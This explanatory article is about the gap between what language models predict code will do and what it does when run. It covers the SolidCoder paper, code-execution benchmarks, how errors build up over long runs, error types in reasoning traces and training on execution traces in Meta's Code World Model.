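# The mental-reality gap: language models that imagine running code and approve code that is wrong

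## What is the mental-reality gap?

The mental-reality gap is the difference between what a language model predicts a program will do and what the program does when it runs. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) introduced the term and illustrated it with the beginner's exercise of rotating the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right, which should give [3, 1, 2]. A model checks a program for this task by tracing it in text and concludes, "Output matches expected. PASS". When it runs, the program returns [2, 3, 1], which is the list rotated to the left, and the test halts with an error.

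A tiny slip can cause such an error. In Python, `lst[-k:] + lst[:-k]` rotates a list to the right by k places, and `lst[k:] + lst[:k]` rotates it to the left. The two look similar, and a reader who doesn't work out what each slice contains can mistake one for the other.

Lee and Huang, of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, posted their paper in April 2026 and published it in July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They were writing about systems in which a model traces its own code in text and treats the trace as a check. Their own system, SolidCoder, runs the code instead. They compare the model to a blindfold chess player who declares victory without having moved a piece on the board. "Believes" in the definition is shorthand, since an observer can see only the text in which the model describes a run and gives its verdict.

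Lee and Huang divide the gap in two. The Specification Gap, or specification error, is a required case that the model never considered. For example, the right-hand rotation above returns [1, 2, 3] unchanged for k = 4, although rotating three items four steps to the right is the same as rotating them one step. A model that never considers a k larger than the list's length will miss this. The Verification Gap is the wrong approval of code for a case that the model did consider, as in the PASS for [1, 2, 3]. Verification errors include both this false acceptance and false rejection, where the model rejects correct code.

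### Writing a program and imagining its run

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe a model that takes a problem description as one string of characters and writes a program one token at a time. A computer can compile and run the program only after the model produces a marker for the end of the code. Because nothing runs while the model writes, a program can read well and fail completely. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) give an example from the early model GPT-2, which was asked to count certain pairs of sorted arrays. Its program builds tables of factorials and multiplies two binomial coefficients, as a competent solution might, but it passes none of the tests.

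Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. An older way to get such working is chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to produce intermediate steps and improves its performance on complex tasks (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*). The working may include a step-by-step trace of the program on some input, but the model writes this trace as text, without the program being run.

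An execution trace is the sequence of steps and variable values that a program goes through on a given input. The method in *The Imitation Game* (2026) collects real traces by placing probes at meaningful points in a program, running it and recording the state at each probe. Mental simulation means trying to work out in text what the program would do, without running it. Students know this exercise as code tracing, in which they follow a short program in their heads and predict its output. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) describes code tracing as a common exam question.

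Mental simulation can be correct. In a log that Lee and Huang reproduce, OpenAI's model GPT-4o had written a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. It then traced the function on the list [1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0] with a threshold of 0.3. Sorting gives [1.0, 2.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0]. The first neighbours differ by 1.0, the next by 0.8 and the next by 0.2, which is below 0.3, so the function returns True, as it would if a computer ran it. This trace and the imagined rotation both ended in a pass, so a reader can't tell from the verdict alone which of them was sound.

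### Tests, scores and oracles

Programming problems usually come with a few sample tests, which are pairs of input and correct output that the solver can see. To be accepted, a solution must also pass a larger set of hidden tests. Li and colleagues show a typical problem from the contest site Codeforces. Given two strings, the program must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The four sample pairs have the answers YES, NO, NO and YES. A program that guessed at random would get all four right one time in sixteen, and a wrong but partly sensible rule would do so far more often.

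The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the first submitted program passes all hidden tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k by generating n programs for each problem, counting the c programs that pass, and averaging over the problems:

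$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. For k = 1, the expression in brackets reduces to c/n. If 50 of 200 programs for a problem pass, pass@1 is 25 percent and pass@10 is about 95 percent, but the higher figure is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the ten programs is right.

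To judge whether an output is right, a tester needs an oracle, such as a known answer or a trusted program. Running the code does not supply one. The rotation program's output of [2, 3, 1] is evidence of an error only if the tester knows that the answer should be [3, 1, 2]. Li and colleagues already had trusted programs. To make extra tests, they altered existing inputs, ran 30 correct solutions on each altered input, and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. A new problem may not have a correct solution yet, which Lee and Huang call the missing-oracle problem. A property check partly solves this by testing for something that every right output must satisfy, so the tester does not need to know the exact output.

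### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on the gap comes from a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of grading.

- HumanEval, by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each asks for one function that fits a short description, and has 7.7 tests on average. An extended version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 tests per problem, by the count in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).
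- CodeContests, by Li and colleagues, has 165 test problems from Codeforces, with about 200 tests for each.
- APPS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems from coding websites, at introductory, interview and competition level. Half of them are for testing, with 21.2 tests each on average.
- LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of contest problems with release dates, so that testers can grade a model only on problems newer than its training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, count 511 from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024.
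- SWE-bench has 2,294 problems from real issues in 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. As *SWE-bench* (2023) describes the task, the model must edit an existing codebase to resolve the issue, often across several files.

Lee and Huang tested on HumanEval, CodeContests and 150 problems from APPS. They left SWE-bench for later work because much of its difficulty comes from finding and coordinating edits in a large codebase, which would have obscured the errors of judgement they wanted to observe.

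In LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues separately test two abilities a model needs to judge code. In the code-execution task, the model receives a program and an input and predicts what the program returns. In the test-output task, it receives the problem statement and an input, but no program, and predicts what a correct program should return. To judge the rotation program soundly, a model must predict both that it returns [2, 3, 1] and that it should return [3, 1, 2]. The model in Lee and Huang's example had the correct expected output but mispredicted what the program returns.

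All of this research uses hidden tests to decide whether a program is correct, but the tests are sometimes wrong. For each of several problem collections, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem. In HumanEval, 30 percent of these programs were wrong, and in APPS, 60 percent. Adding tests to CodeContests and removing poorly tested problems reduced the share there from 62 percent to 4 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a rate below 1 percent for APPS problems with only two tests, but they divided the 8 wrong programs they found by the total number of two-test problems, nearly 900. Only 12 programs had passed the tests, so two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong.

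Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench uses two sets of hidden tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One set fails until the issue is fixed, and the other checks that unrelated functions still work. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, from a vetted subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the 138. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that doesn't use that name fails. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this subset, partly because of these faults and partly because the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Faulty tests can also make counts of a model's false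 acceptances or false rejections wrong.

### Faulty code and faulty judgement

When researchers speak of "code hallucination", they usually mean a fault in the code, such as a call to a library function that does not exist. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to code that looks plausible but does not run as expected or does not meet the requirements, and sorts such faults into mapping, naming, resource and logic hallucinations. Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 60 papers, use the term in much the same way. They add that a hallucination, unlike an ordinary mistake, is confident and unfounded, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart because both show up as wrong output.

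The mental-reality gap concerns errors in judging code, which can occur separately from errors in writing it. If a model invents a library function, runs the program and reports the crash, it has written bad code but judged it correctly. A model that rejects a correct sorting function because its imagined trace skipped a step has misjudged good code. In the rotation example, the code and the judgement are both wrong.

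The word "hallucination" is coming to be used more loosely, though. Lee and Huang themselves call the imagined traces hallucinations. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, a study of automated program repair, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the word to the intermediate material that guides a patch as well as to the final patch. They tested three models on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs, and found that the models often hallucinated when trying to understand a bug as well as when repairing it. A false account of what the buggy program does could count both as a hallucination in their sense and as a case of the gap.

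### When the model's verdict decides

A model's false belief about a program does little harm if somebody tests the program properly before using it, but it matters when the model's own verdict is the last check. Lee and Huang built on CodeSIM, a 2025 system by Islam, Ali and Parvez in which a model simulates its plan before writing any code, and simulates again to find the bug when the code fails a test. They argue that a system that relies on such simulation will approve faulty programs and submit them as final answers, and that repeated self-checking can reinforce an error. In the rotation example, there is no reason to start debugging after a PASS. A benchmark's hidden tests then catch the mistake and the model loses a point, but outside a benchmark there may be no hidden tests, and the faulty program goes into use.

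The choice among candidate programs can greatly affect how many problems a model solves. In a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, the model Codex-S wrote at least one correct function in 100 attempts for 77.5 percent of the HumanEval problems, and the unit tests could identify it. Without the tests, choosing the attempt with the highest average probability per token solved 44.5 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for a single attempt. Ranking by probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with the tests. Token probability is a cruder signal than a trace, and models have improved greatly since then, but users still have to choose among candidate programs when they have no tests to identify a correct one. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models to simulate running code and use the simulated results to select one of several programs or repair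 the one they have.

A coding agent is a model in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, so it can run code instead of imagining the run. Lee and Huang therefore consider the technical barrier to real execution largely gone. The model still chooses which commands to run, decides whether their output counts as success, and declares the work finished.

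## How accurately can language models predict what a program will do?

Researchers usually measure mental simulation by asking a model to predict a program's output, as in the code-execution task of LiveCodeBench, and comparing the prediction with what the program returns when it runs. The actual output is the right answer even if the program has bugs, so the missing-oracle problem does not arise.

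### Short functions

Much later work on this task starts from *CRUXEval*, a benchmark built by Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024). They had an open model, Code Llama 34B, write about 102,000 small Python functions, each using a standard operation on strings, lists or dictionaries, along with inputs for them. They ran the functions to record the true outputs, then filtered out any that imported other code, behaved randomly or needed difficult arithmetic. They drew 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines from the rest, which they thought a good programmer could work out mentally in about a minute each.

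GPT-4, the best model tested, predicted 63 percent of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and about 81 percent when it wrote out its steps first. Some of its mistakes were on very simple code. One function removes any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", it finds no a's at the end, removes the two e's and returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is what the function would return if it removed the e's first. On 54 of the 800 functions, GPT-4 was wrong in all ten attempts even when it wrote out its steps.

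Gu and colleagues also found that a model could get better at writing code without getting better at predicting what code outputs. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama trained further on material from GPT models, scored 73.2 percent on the HumanEval code-writing test, up from Code Llama's 53.7 percent, but was not significantly better at predicting outputs.

Programs of this size are no longer hard for the best models. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* compares 13 models on tracing problems from a first programming course. Frontier models solve them reliably, while models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) still struggle to follow the program's execution.

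### Longer runs and intermediate values

In October 2026, researchers at the company Intent Computing, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Georgia Tech published a much harder benchmark in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these cases, 318 come from hard contest problems in LiveCodeBench, 22 from CodeContests and 30 from textbook algorithms. The other 30 are different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python graph library.

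Every case has one input that leads to a shorter run and one that leads to a longer run, and the model gets four tasks:

- predict the final output for the shorter run;
- predict the final output for the longer run;
- predict the values of certain variables at a fixed point inside a loop of the longer run;
- predict the same variables just after that loop ends.

For the tasks on intermediate values, the researchers added a few lines that stopped the program at the chosen point and printed the variables. Each model saw these lines and answered each task once, in a fresh session, without tools, search or code execution. The researchers tested three models with reasoning on high and with it off, and a fourth, GLM-5.3, on high only. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's minimal setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the responses received.

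| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Inside the loop | After the loop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
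| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

The four models with high reasoning score within 11 points of each other on short runs but are about 50 points apart on intermediate values, so testing only short outputs would have hidden most of the difference between them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol gets more than a third of the intermediate values wrong.

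Part of that drop occurs because a final output may be one number, while an intermediate state can contain several values, all of which must be right. If a model got each of three values right 87 percent of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 66 percent of the time. The added lines and the required format may also cause errors. However, the researchers accepted correct answers in a badly formatted wrapper, and only 49 of 11,200 requests returned nothing, so neither wrapper errors nor empty responses explain the low scores.

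The models got almost none of the NetworkX tasks right. The routine uses the network simplex method to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network whose links have limited capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 tasks correctly, and none of the 60 on intermediate values. No other setting answered any correctly. Grading here required an exact character-for-character match, but ignoring spaces and line breaks at the ends would have added only five correct answers across all seven settings. A single routine can't represent library code in general, but it shows how low the best model's accuracy can fall on code that programmers use.

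### What written reasoning adds

Changing the reasoning setting from off to high raised overall accuracy by 33.1 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, 49.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek and Qwen got almost no intermediate values right, probably because a model with reasoning off must start its answer as soon as it has read the program and has nowhere to write down each variable's value. With reasoning on, it can record the values after each pass through a loop and use them in the next. Providers define their settings differently and allow different amounts of computation, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared between companies.

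Reasoning also helped in a test with programs that keep data between requests. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gave models the code of a small service, such as a bank ledger or a rate limiter, and a record of earlier calls to it. It then made one change to the service and asked for the responses to 40 further calls, one at a time. In one scenario, the rate limiter starts rejecting any request of size 1. Three of the later calls fail as a direct result. Three more get different responses because the rejected requests no longer count towards the total, and a model can predict these only by tracking the changed counters.

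Zhang's main score covers the responses that the change affects. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score from 62.3 to 81.1 percent when the prompt included the correct responses to recent calls, and from 24.6 to 34.5 percent when the prompt left out every call made since the change. Reasoning therefore improved single predictions far more than it helped the model reconstruct a state missing from the prompt.

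Models trained for reasoning are not always better predictors, however. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 445 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the model predicts which lines of a program will run on a given input. In the other, it changes the input so that the program takes a branch it had missed. Some general-purpose models did better on the pairs than larger models or models built for reasoning. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so turning reasoning on and off in a single model is a cleaner test of what the written steps contribute.

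### One loop, worked by hand

One of the LiveCodeBench cases, abc310_e, shows how much the longer runs demand. The core of the program is a loop that reads a string `S` of zeros and ones, one character per pass. It keeps a running total, `ans`, and two counters, `cnt0` and `cnt1`, which all start at 0. On each pass it works out two new numbers:

- if the character is 0, `dp0` is 1 and `dp1` is the sum of the two counters;
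- if the character is 1, `dp0` is the current value of `cnt1`, and `dp1` is one more than `cnt0`.

The loop then adds `dp1` to `ans` and stores `dp0` and `dp1` as the new `cnt0` and `cnt1`, whichever character it read. After the last character, the program prints `ans`.

The program counts the unbroken stretches of the string that give 1 when their characters are combined from left to right with NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. At each character, `dp0` holds the number of stretches ending there that give 0, and `dp1` holds the number that give 1.

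The shorter run uses S = 00110:

| Pass | Character | `cnt0`, `cnt1` before | `dp0` | `dp1` | `ans` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. An error in an intermediate step usually makes the final answer wrong. For example, a model that wrote 1 instead of 2 for `dp1` in pass 3, and made no other mistake, would finish with 7.

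The longer run uses "01" repeated 501 times, which is 1,002 characters. Each pass assigns five values, so a full trace has 5,010 assignments, compared with 25 for the short run. For the task inside the loop, the program stops after 501 passes, when `ans` is 63,250 and both `cnt1` and `dp1` are 500. After the loop, `ans` is 251,502, which is the correct output, and both `cnt1` and `dp1` are 2.

Nobody would work through all 1,002 passes by hand. After the first eight or so, a pattern appears. The zero in the k-th "01" adds 2(k − 1) to `ans` and the one adds 2, so the pair adds 2k. The total for 501 pairs is

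$$\sum_{k=1}^{501} 2k = 501 \times 502 = 251{,}502$$

The same pattern gives the value inside the loop. After 501 passes the program has finished 250 pairs and read one more zero, so `ans` is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. It is easy to be off by one pass here, and a model that stopped after 502 would answer 63,252. The shortcut replaces thousands of small operations with a few that need care. The model has to notice that the string repeats, work out how many pairs there are, find the right stopping point and do one multiplication.

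### Do errors build up with every step?

A simple model of mental simulation treats every step as a separate chance to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error. The chance that it gets through n steps without a mistake is

$$P(\text{correct}) = s^n$$

If a simulator gets each step right with probability s = 0.999, its chance of getting all n steps right is s^n, which is 99.5 percent for a five-step run and about 37 percent for a 1,000-step run. If this formula were right, even a very accurate simulator would fail on most long runs.

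GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls from 93 percent on short runs to 77 percent on long ones, a much slower decline than the formula gives. Under the formula, accuracy would fall that far once a run was 3.6 times as long. The longer run in abc310_e has 200 times as many passes, which would bring 93 percent down to practically zero. This comparison is rough because an average over many programs mixes easy ones with hard ones and would not follow a single curve.

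The odds of an error give a better test. Under the formula, the odds of a wrong answer after n steps are $(1-s^n)/s^n$, which equals $s^{-n}-1$. If the run becomes twice as long, the odds grow by a factor of

$$\frac{s^{-2n}-1}{s^{-n}-1} = s^{-n}+1$$

This is always more than 2. So each doubling of the run should at least double the odds of a wrong answer.

The October benchmark includes a statistical analysis of 8,721 answers on 313 Python programs, adjusted for the collection each program came from, the kind of task and the model setting. Doubling the length of a run was associated with an increase of only about 5 percent in the odds of error, with a 95 percent interval from a 1 percent decrease to an 11 percent increase.

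They also looked at cumulative state load, which adds up how much data the program holds at every step. If $|S_t|$ is the amount at step t of a run with T steps, the load is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

A long run with many variables has a high load. After adjusting for run length and for the largest amount of data held at one time, the researchers found no evidence that a higher load adds to errors. Doubling the load multiplied the odds of error by 0.859, with an interval from 0.733 to 1.006. If every value at every step were a chance to make a mistake, load should predict errors well.

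Language models were less accurate on longer runs of the same program. In 2,397 pairs of short and long Python runs, 528 answers went from right to wrong with the longer input and 147 went from wrong to right, a net loss of about 16 percentage points. Longer inputs also bring larger numbers and different branches, so length alone may not explain the loss. Length, peak size and load rise together so closely that the analysis can hardly separate their effects. When the analysis includes load, the estimated effects of length and peak size both grow to about 20 percent per doubling. Adjusting for the kind of task also removes much of the contrast between short and long runs, and differences in difficulty among programs weaken whatever link remains. The evidence does rule out a fixed risk of error per step that applies to every program.

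One reason is that models may skip most of the steps. They can find a formula, as in the "01" pattern above, or recognise a familiar algorithm and work out its result another way. If a program sorts a list, for example, a model can write the sorted list without following the swaps, so the number of swaps hardly matters. Shortcuts probably help less with the network simplex routine, because finding the cheapest flow takes a lot of work by any method. The researchers point out that accuracy alone cannot show which of these strategies a model used.

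A model can still make mistakes when given a shortcut. In a small side experiment on 12 hard programs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about each program, such as a recurrence, that could save it from working through every step. With three attempts per program, it got 26 of 36 answers right, compared with 24 without the rule. When they asked it to show its reasoning, it got 24 right with or without the rule. In some answers, the model restated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error, misread the input or copied something wrongly.

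Models can't use most of their shortcuts on randomly generated programs. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested four models on 116 randomly generated Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The models were asked to carry out one step at a time, and each run stopped at the first mistake. The share of runs without a mistake fell sharply after about 20 steps. Even for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was below 25 percent from step 60 onwards. Under the compounding formula, 25 percent at step 60 would mean about 97.7 percent accuracy per step.

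That is a far steeper decline than on the contest programs. The share still doesn't quite follow the formula, under which it would fall fastest at the very start. Lima and colleagues left the models on their default settings, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 wrote much less per run than Gemini, so the results are little evidence of what these models could do with high reasoning.

In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 model variants how many identical items a list contained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted exactly up to a certain length, then suddenly began giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far from the correct count. The other models failed just as abruptly, each at its own limit, and variants with reasoning gained little. Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited supply of internal states,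 much as a person counts on their fingers, so the risk of error is close to zero until the supply runs out and very high afterwards.

Zhang's services fit the formula best, though only partly. When given the correct earlier responses, DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted 75.1 percent of all responses exactly. If its errors were independent, the first would typically come at the third call, and it would get all 40 calls right about once in 100,000 scenarios. When the model had to continue from its own predictions, the first error did typically come at the third call, but it got all 40 right in 3 of 255 scenarios, over a thousand times as often as expected from independent errors. Some scenarios are much easier than others, so the formula can describe a typical run fairly well and still greatly underestimate how often a whole trace is correct.

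### Where an imagined run goes wrong

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps that fail by reading the traces that models wrote before giving a wrong answer. They used 427 Python programs, 164 from HumanEval+ and 263 from the medium and hard problems of LiveCodeBench. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge cases, such as empty strings or the largest allowed values, and two invalid inputs, such as text in place of a number. On invalid inputs, the model was supposed to recognise the problem instead of predicting an output.

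The four models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and one from OpenAI. Their accuracy ranged from roughly 85 to 98 percent, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input. Together they failed on 503 of 8,540 attempts with regular inputs and 921 of 8,540 with edge inputs. The failure rate on edge inputs was about one and a half times the rate on regular inputs for Claude, and nearly four times for the OpenAI model. Some edge inputs were also long, such as a string of 100 opening brackets and one closing bracket, so the extra failures reflect length as well as unusual cases.

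Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the failures on regular and edge inputs into nine types. Their counts for the four models add up to 1,400.

| Type of error | Count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Arithmetic, number conversions or counting the items in a list |
| Indexing | 127 | Taking the wrong part of a list or string, or looping in the wrong direction |
| Misreported output | 116 | Correct steps followed by a different final answer |
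| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out lines that change a value |
| Lack of verification | 99 | Drawing a plausible conclusion without checking it |
| Misread input | 97 | Working from a different input or the wrong length |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging the condition of a branch or loop wrongly |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Mistaking what a standard Python function returns |
| Hallucination | 34 | Making up a number or a crash |

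Computation errors make up nearly half of the total. In one, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 and carried the wrong number into later terms. Claude made an indexing error on the loop `for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`, which it took to run through −11, −10 and so on up to −1. The third number makes the range count down, and 0 is above −11, so the range is empty and the loop steps Claude described never happen. Gemini misreported an output when it correctly built the string "aaayyyaba" but gave its answer as "aaayyyaab".

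Models did not reliably make more errors on more complicated code. Abdollahi and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, and found an average of 2.78 for programs with failures and 4.10 for those without. The October benchmark showed no consistent link between this measure and errors. The work a program does on a particular input seems to matter more than how complicated its code looks.

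Abdollahi and colleagues then tested whether a calculator-like tool could repair computation errors. For each of 439 errors, they wrote and ran a line of Python for the calculation the model had got wrong. They gave the model the correct result, along with the part of its trace before the mistake, and asked it to continue. This corrected 258 of the errors, or about 59 percent. In the remaining 181, some models failed to use the correct value or made a new mistake later in the trace. The researchers located each mistake themselves, whereas a model working alone would have to find its own. They didn't test how many errors the model would have corrected by trying again from the same point without the tool's result.

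The study's highest scores are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which OpenAI model achieved them. It calls the model o4-mini when it describes the method, GPT-4o in the main results and GPT-4o mini in the tool experiment. These are different models, and o4-mini is the most likely candidate because it is the only reasoning model of the three and the study is about reasoning models.

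The second is that all 427 programs are correct reference solutions. A model can often predict a correct program's output by working out what the problem asks for, without following the code. On a faulty program, the same method gives the output the program should have produced, which is the mistake in a false acceptance. The method works less well on the random functions in CRUXEval, because they don't solve any stated problem.

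### Newer models

Models have improved since GPT-5.6 Sol, but the closest published test of the newer ones does not involve predicting what programs do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on elementary tasks without tools. The exam's 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers, at Google, kept only questions that most people could solve and that at least one earlier model had sometimes got wrong. Eight of the 136 groups require the model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule, which is the exam's closest task to tracing a program.

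The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would get all sixteen answers right when it answered each of the four variants in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent. If errors were independent, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get all sixteen right only about 61 percent of the time, so the failures are concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from questions about images, which have little to do with code.

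These scores don't apply to a loop of 1,002 passes, but they show that a model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even on an easy task. The October benchmark kept only one answer per task, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 93 percent on short runs doesn't measure how many of those programs it would predict correctly every time.

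## Does training on execution traces make the predictions reliable?

Training on execution traces makes a model much better at predicting what short functions return. The benefit is smaller on longer programs, and there is little evidence so far that it helps with real software. Most code that models learn from is plain source text, which seldom shows the values that variables take during a run, and trace training adds those values.

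The idea of training on execution traces is older than current language models. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) follows it back to neural networks built in 2014 to imitate program execution, and to a 2021 study by Nye and colleagues in which models wrote out intermediate values on a "scratchpad". The main large-scale example is the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM). Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team published the model and its training method in *CWM* (2025).

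### From a recorded run to training text

Python can report every step of a run to a recording program. Each record in CWM's data holds an event (such as entering a function, reaching a line or returning), the function's local variables at that moment, and the corresponding line of code. The records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

With new names for the function and its variables, a small example from the CodeGen Team's prompts looks like this:

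```python
def grow(start, rounds):
    total = start
    for step in range(rounds):
        total += total * step
    return total
```

Calling `grow(1, 3)` produces the following trace inside the function. For each line, the table lists only the variables that have changed, with their values just before the line runs.

| Event | Changed variables | Line |
|---|---|---|
| call | start = 1, rounds = 3 | `def grow(start, rounds):` |
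| line | none | `total = start` |
| line | total = 1 | `for step in range(rounds):` |
| line | step = 0 | `total += total * step` |
| line | none | `for step in range(rounds):` |
| line | step = 1 | `total += total * step` |
| line | total = 2 | `for step in range(rounds):` |
| line | step = 2 | `total += total * step` |
| line | total = 6 | `for step in range(rounds):` |
| line | none | `return total` |
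| return | result 6 | `return total` |

The team turns the trace into text by writing the variables as a dictionary, replacing each unchanged value with two dots, and marking the boundaries between records with special tokens. The program's source code comes before the trace. The model then learns to continue the text one token at a time, as it does with any other text. After the row with step = 2, it must predict that the loop line comes next and that total is now 6, which it can't do reliably without working out 2 + 2 × 2.

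The traces came from four sources:

- more than 120 million Python functions, with inputs that the team generated automatically;
- contest solutions written by a Llama model, both correct and incorrect, of which 33,000 programs with 70,000 traces remained from an initial 262,000;
- the unit tests of more than 21,000 prepared software repositories, traced at about 70,000 points in their history;
- about 75 million traces that another model had rewritten as ordinary prose, which can summarise a repetitive loop instead of listing every pass.

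For the contest programs, the team discarded any trace with more than 10,000 line events or more than a megabyte of data. CWM's training data therefore excluded the longest of these runs, which are among the hardest to simulate.

CWM's training had four stages. The first used 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. The second, called mid-training, added 5 trillion tokens, 30 percent of which were execution traces and records of coding agents at work. The third was fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of example answers, and the fourth was reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

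### What CWM can predict

On CRUXEval's short functions, the finished CWM predicts 87.7 percent of outputs correctly when it writes a full trace, and 58.1 percent when it must predict the return value directly in the same format. Ordinary written reasoning scores higher, at 94.3 percent, but takes 1,164 tokens on average against 497 for a trace. Before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, traces scored 87.3 percent and reasoning 83.3 percent. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning by 11 points and left trace prediction almost unchanged, so trace data alone can't account for CWM's best score.

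Within the traces, about 97 percent of the predicted variable states match the real ones exactly. Rahmani (2026) examined CWM's errors in *Debugging code world models*. In his CRUXEval run, text strings made up 46 percent of the outputs but 73 percent of the wrong predictions. He then nested simple functions so that each worked on the result of the last. With five layers, CWM got all 70 test cases right for numbers, lists and other non-string data. For strings it got 25 of 100 right, although he had kept only string functions that it handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. If errors at that rate were independent, about 79 percent of the predictions would be correct after five layers.

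Rahmani attributes this to how the model divides text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token by itself, but inside `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens. A model asked to split the string at `-.` may therefore fail to find it. Rewriting the programs to expose more intermediate values raised the five-layer score by only 3 points.

CWM also fails on long runs because it loses track of which command comes next. Rahmani gave it programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. Usually CWM had written a next command that was not in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step and left CWM to predict only the values, it was still right 90 percent of the time after 128 shuffles, which corresponds to about 99.9 percent accuracy per step.

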